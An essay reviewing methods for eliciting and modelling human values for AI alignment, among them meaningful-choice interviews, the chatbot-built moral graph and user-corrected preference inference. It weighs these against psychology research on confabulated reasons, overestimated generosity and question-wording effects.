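In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) designed an interview that centers on the difference between valuing something for its effects and valuing it as part of a good life. He points out that people decide what to look for before they choose between options. Someone who wants to be witty at work spends meetings searching for jokes, which leaves less attention for being tactful or precise. Edelman calls such a habit an attentional policy, and thinks it reveals more about a person than the joke they make.

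He counts a policy as a value only if the person sees it as part of living well. A driver watches the road to avoid crashing, and would gladly let a machine do it. Someone who has decided to be more open with friends would not send a clone to do it for her, even if the clone would bring her the same benefits. The interviewer asks questions like these to distinguish values from policies that are only a means to an end.

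The interviewer also compares what people say with what they have done. Someone who claims to value openness should be able to describe recent chances to be open, including some she let pass. She should also know when openness would be out of place, such as when giving a stranger directions.

Edelman's main example is Janet, who takes a job at a company he calls Soulcrushingjobs.com. She says that her children need to eat, that she would feel crushing guilt if she turned the job down, and that she believes in taking responsibility for her family. The interviewer asks what else she considered. If she was looking for ways to take responsibility, she will have considered many different ones, and Edelman calls taking the job a meaningful choice. If she was desperate for any job that would feed her family, she will have considered few options. The choice then shows only that she was in a difficult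 position, and Edelman would not count it as a preference.

This test works poorly for people who have few options. A mother with three days to find the rent may consider only jobs because she takes responsibility seriously. Her guilt may come from the same conviction, and if so, it makes little sense to treat the guilt as pressure and the conviction as a value. Edelman says his tests nearly always agree, but he gives no data. He also concedes that his method requires more introspection than recording choices does, and that its results are much harder to verify.

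### Asking which values are wiser

Three years later, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot conduct a version of this interview with 500 Americans representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant considered how an AI system should answer one of three users: a Christian girl asking what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asking how to deal with a son who won't do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 carried.

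The GPT-4 chatbot asked what the system should pay attention to in its answer. If a participant replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked what good the slogan was meant to protect, or about a time when the participant had lived by the value. It then wrote a "values card" listing what to pay attention to, which the participant could edit. About 97 percent of participants got a card, including some who had started with slogans like "Abortion is murder".

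GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which someone moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser, and if a majority said yes, the researchers linked the two values. The resulting network, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 links. They ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. A value ranks highly if people consider it wiser than other highly ranked values.

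Asking for reasons can bring out experience that a simple vote would miss. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which meant making one's own choice with good information. It rose towards the top of the ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

About 89 percent of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89 percent thought that their value had ended up in a fair place in the graph. Those who started with ideological statements were as likely as others to say that their card expressed what they cared about. But these answers do not show that people live by the values on their cards, since nobody checked the stories that the chatbot asked them to tell about their lives.

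The votes about wisdom are weaker evidence than the cards. The researchers had GPT-4 write the stories so that each change of values looked like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. If they had shown half of the participants each story in reverse, they could have measured how much the votes depended on how the story was told.

### Giving values a structure

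Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make a broader case for what they call thick models of value. They argue that preferences mix values with impulses, social pressure and addiction, and that preferences alone give no way to separate them. Writing values down as plain text doesn't solve the problem. A system told to "be helpful" might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas behind the questions, and the instruction doesn't specify which of these is helpful.

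They propose restricting what can count as a value, much as grammar restricts what can count as a sentence but leaves people free to choose what to say. For example, a model might accept only criteria that people see as part of living well, or accept a new value only if it corrects an error or omission in an old one. A system with such a model could record that a user values friendship without also counting the hours she spends scrolling as evidence of a value.

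The rules of such a grammar are themselves normative assumptions. Edelman and colleagues reply that economists who clean up preferences also rely on outside judgements, such as which choices to discard as products of addiction, and that it is better to state those judgements openly. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the rules are right. For example, Edelman and colleagues treat "acquiring wealth" as a mere means, yet a woman who has spent thirty years building up her parents' shop may see making it prosper as part of a good life. They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, and their main working example is the moral graph, which some of the same researchers created.

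### Letting people correct the inference

The methods so far either infer reasons from behaviour or ask for them. Wojtowicz and colleagues combined the two in experiments on moral dilemmas and films. They described each option by ten dimensions that a language model had picked out. Each person made 20 choices. For the dilemmas, people chose the action that was "more ethical or understandable", and for the films, they chose the one they would rather watch right now.

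One group only made choices. After each choice, the other two groups saw what the model had inferred about them on three of the dimensions. People in one of these groups could keep or remove each inference. Those in the other could change it on a five-step scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". The researchers then tested how well the model predicted choices it had not learned from. The table gives the gain in accuracy in percentage points:

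| Change to the model | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten meaningful dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding corrections by keeping or removing inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding corrections on the five-step scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All of these gains were statistically significant, but the small loss was not. Corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices.

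People in all four correction groups preferred the profile of themselves that used their corrections to one based only on their choices. They also rated its predictions as more accurate when the two models disagreed. The preference for the corrected profile was about twice as strong for films as for dilemmas, even though corrections from one of the two film groups did not improve the predictions. These people may have preferred the corrected profile only because they recognised their own edits. Their approval shows that the profile matched how they see themselves, which may differ from how they choose.

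The dilemmas also tested people's judgement rather than their conduct. Someone who consistently says that it is more ethical to own up to a mistake may still keep quiet about one at work. A model that predicts her verdicts has learned something about what she considers ethical, but not how often she acts on it.

### Whether people know their own reasons

People who are asked for their reasons may invent them. In "Lifting the Veil of Morality" (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people to rate statements about moral questions. A trick clipboard then reversed the meaning of two of the statements, so that people appeared to have given the opposite opinion. When the researchers asked them to explain their answers, 69 percent accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for it. An observer should therefore be careful with any method that shows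 people an inference and asks them to confirm it. It is better to test whether a confirmed inference predicts choices that the person has not yet made, as Wojtowicz and colleagues required.

People also overestimate how generous they will be. For "Feeling 'Holier Than Thou'" (2000), Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students whether they would buy a daffodil in a coming charity sale. About 83 percent said they would, but only 43 percent did. The students predicted that 56 percent of their fellow students would buy one, which was much closer. An observer who wants to predict gifts might therefore do better to ask people what others will do. The students' predictions about themselves may still be evidence of what they thought a decent person would do.

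Answers also change with the wording of a question. In an American survey that Donald Rugg reported in 1941, 75 percent of people with an opinion said the country should not "allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 54 percent said it should "forbid" them. Detailed questions about what someone pays attention to may be less sensitive to wording than a question about a principle, though nobody has shown this for the interviews. In the moral graph experiment, when participants picked out values that would be wise to apply to their question, they chose cards written for other questions as often as cards written for their own, at about 38 percent each. The cards therefore don't seem to depend heavily on one question, but the experiment did not test different wordings of the same question.

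People can also sincerely endorse bad norms. Huck Finn would have told an interviewer that helping Jim was wrong. Asking him what he had done lately, as Edelman recommends, would have shown that his conduct conflicted with his stated values, but would not have resolved the conflict. A moral graph made by the people of his home town might have ranked respect for property as the wiser value. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method's results can be no wiser than its participants.

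The methods differ in how far they compare statements with conduct, and in what they do with a feeling that conflicts with a stated value:

| Method | Comparison with conduct | Treatment of the feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Shared norms (Tan Zhi-Xuan and Ong) | Uses conduct alone | May take it for a norm if most people have it |
| Value weights (Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues) | Fits the weights to behaviour | Adds it to the weight of a listed value |
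| Value-to-value inference (de Font-Reaulx) | Starts from conduct but does not check later inferences | Can include it in an outcome's own value |
| Meaningful choice (Edelman) | Asks for recent examples and rejected options | Discounts choices made mainly to escape it |
| Moral graph (Klingefjord and colleagues) | Asks for personal stories without verifying them | Leaves it out unless the person puts it on the card |
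| Corrected inferences (Wojtowicz and colleagues) | Tests the result on further choices | Has no separate place for it |

None of these methods regularly involves asking what the feeling is about, though the answer can change what an observer infers. Daniel says that honesty matters more to him than keeping the peace, but he feels ashamed after telling his mother that she can no longer drive safely. An observer who trusts his words will ignore the shame, while one who trusts the shame will conclude that he values honesty less than he says. If asked, Daniel may explain that he is ashamed of having told her in front of her grandchildren. In that case he values both honesty and his mother's dignity, and the next time he has bad news for her, he should wait until they are alone.
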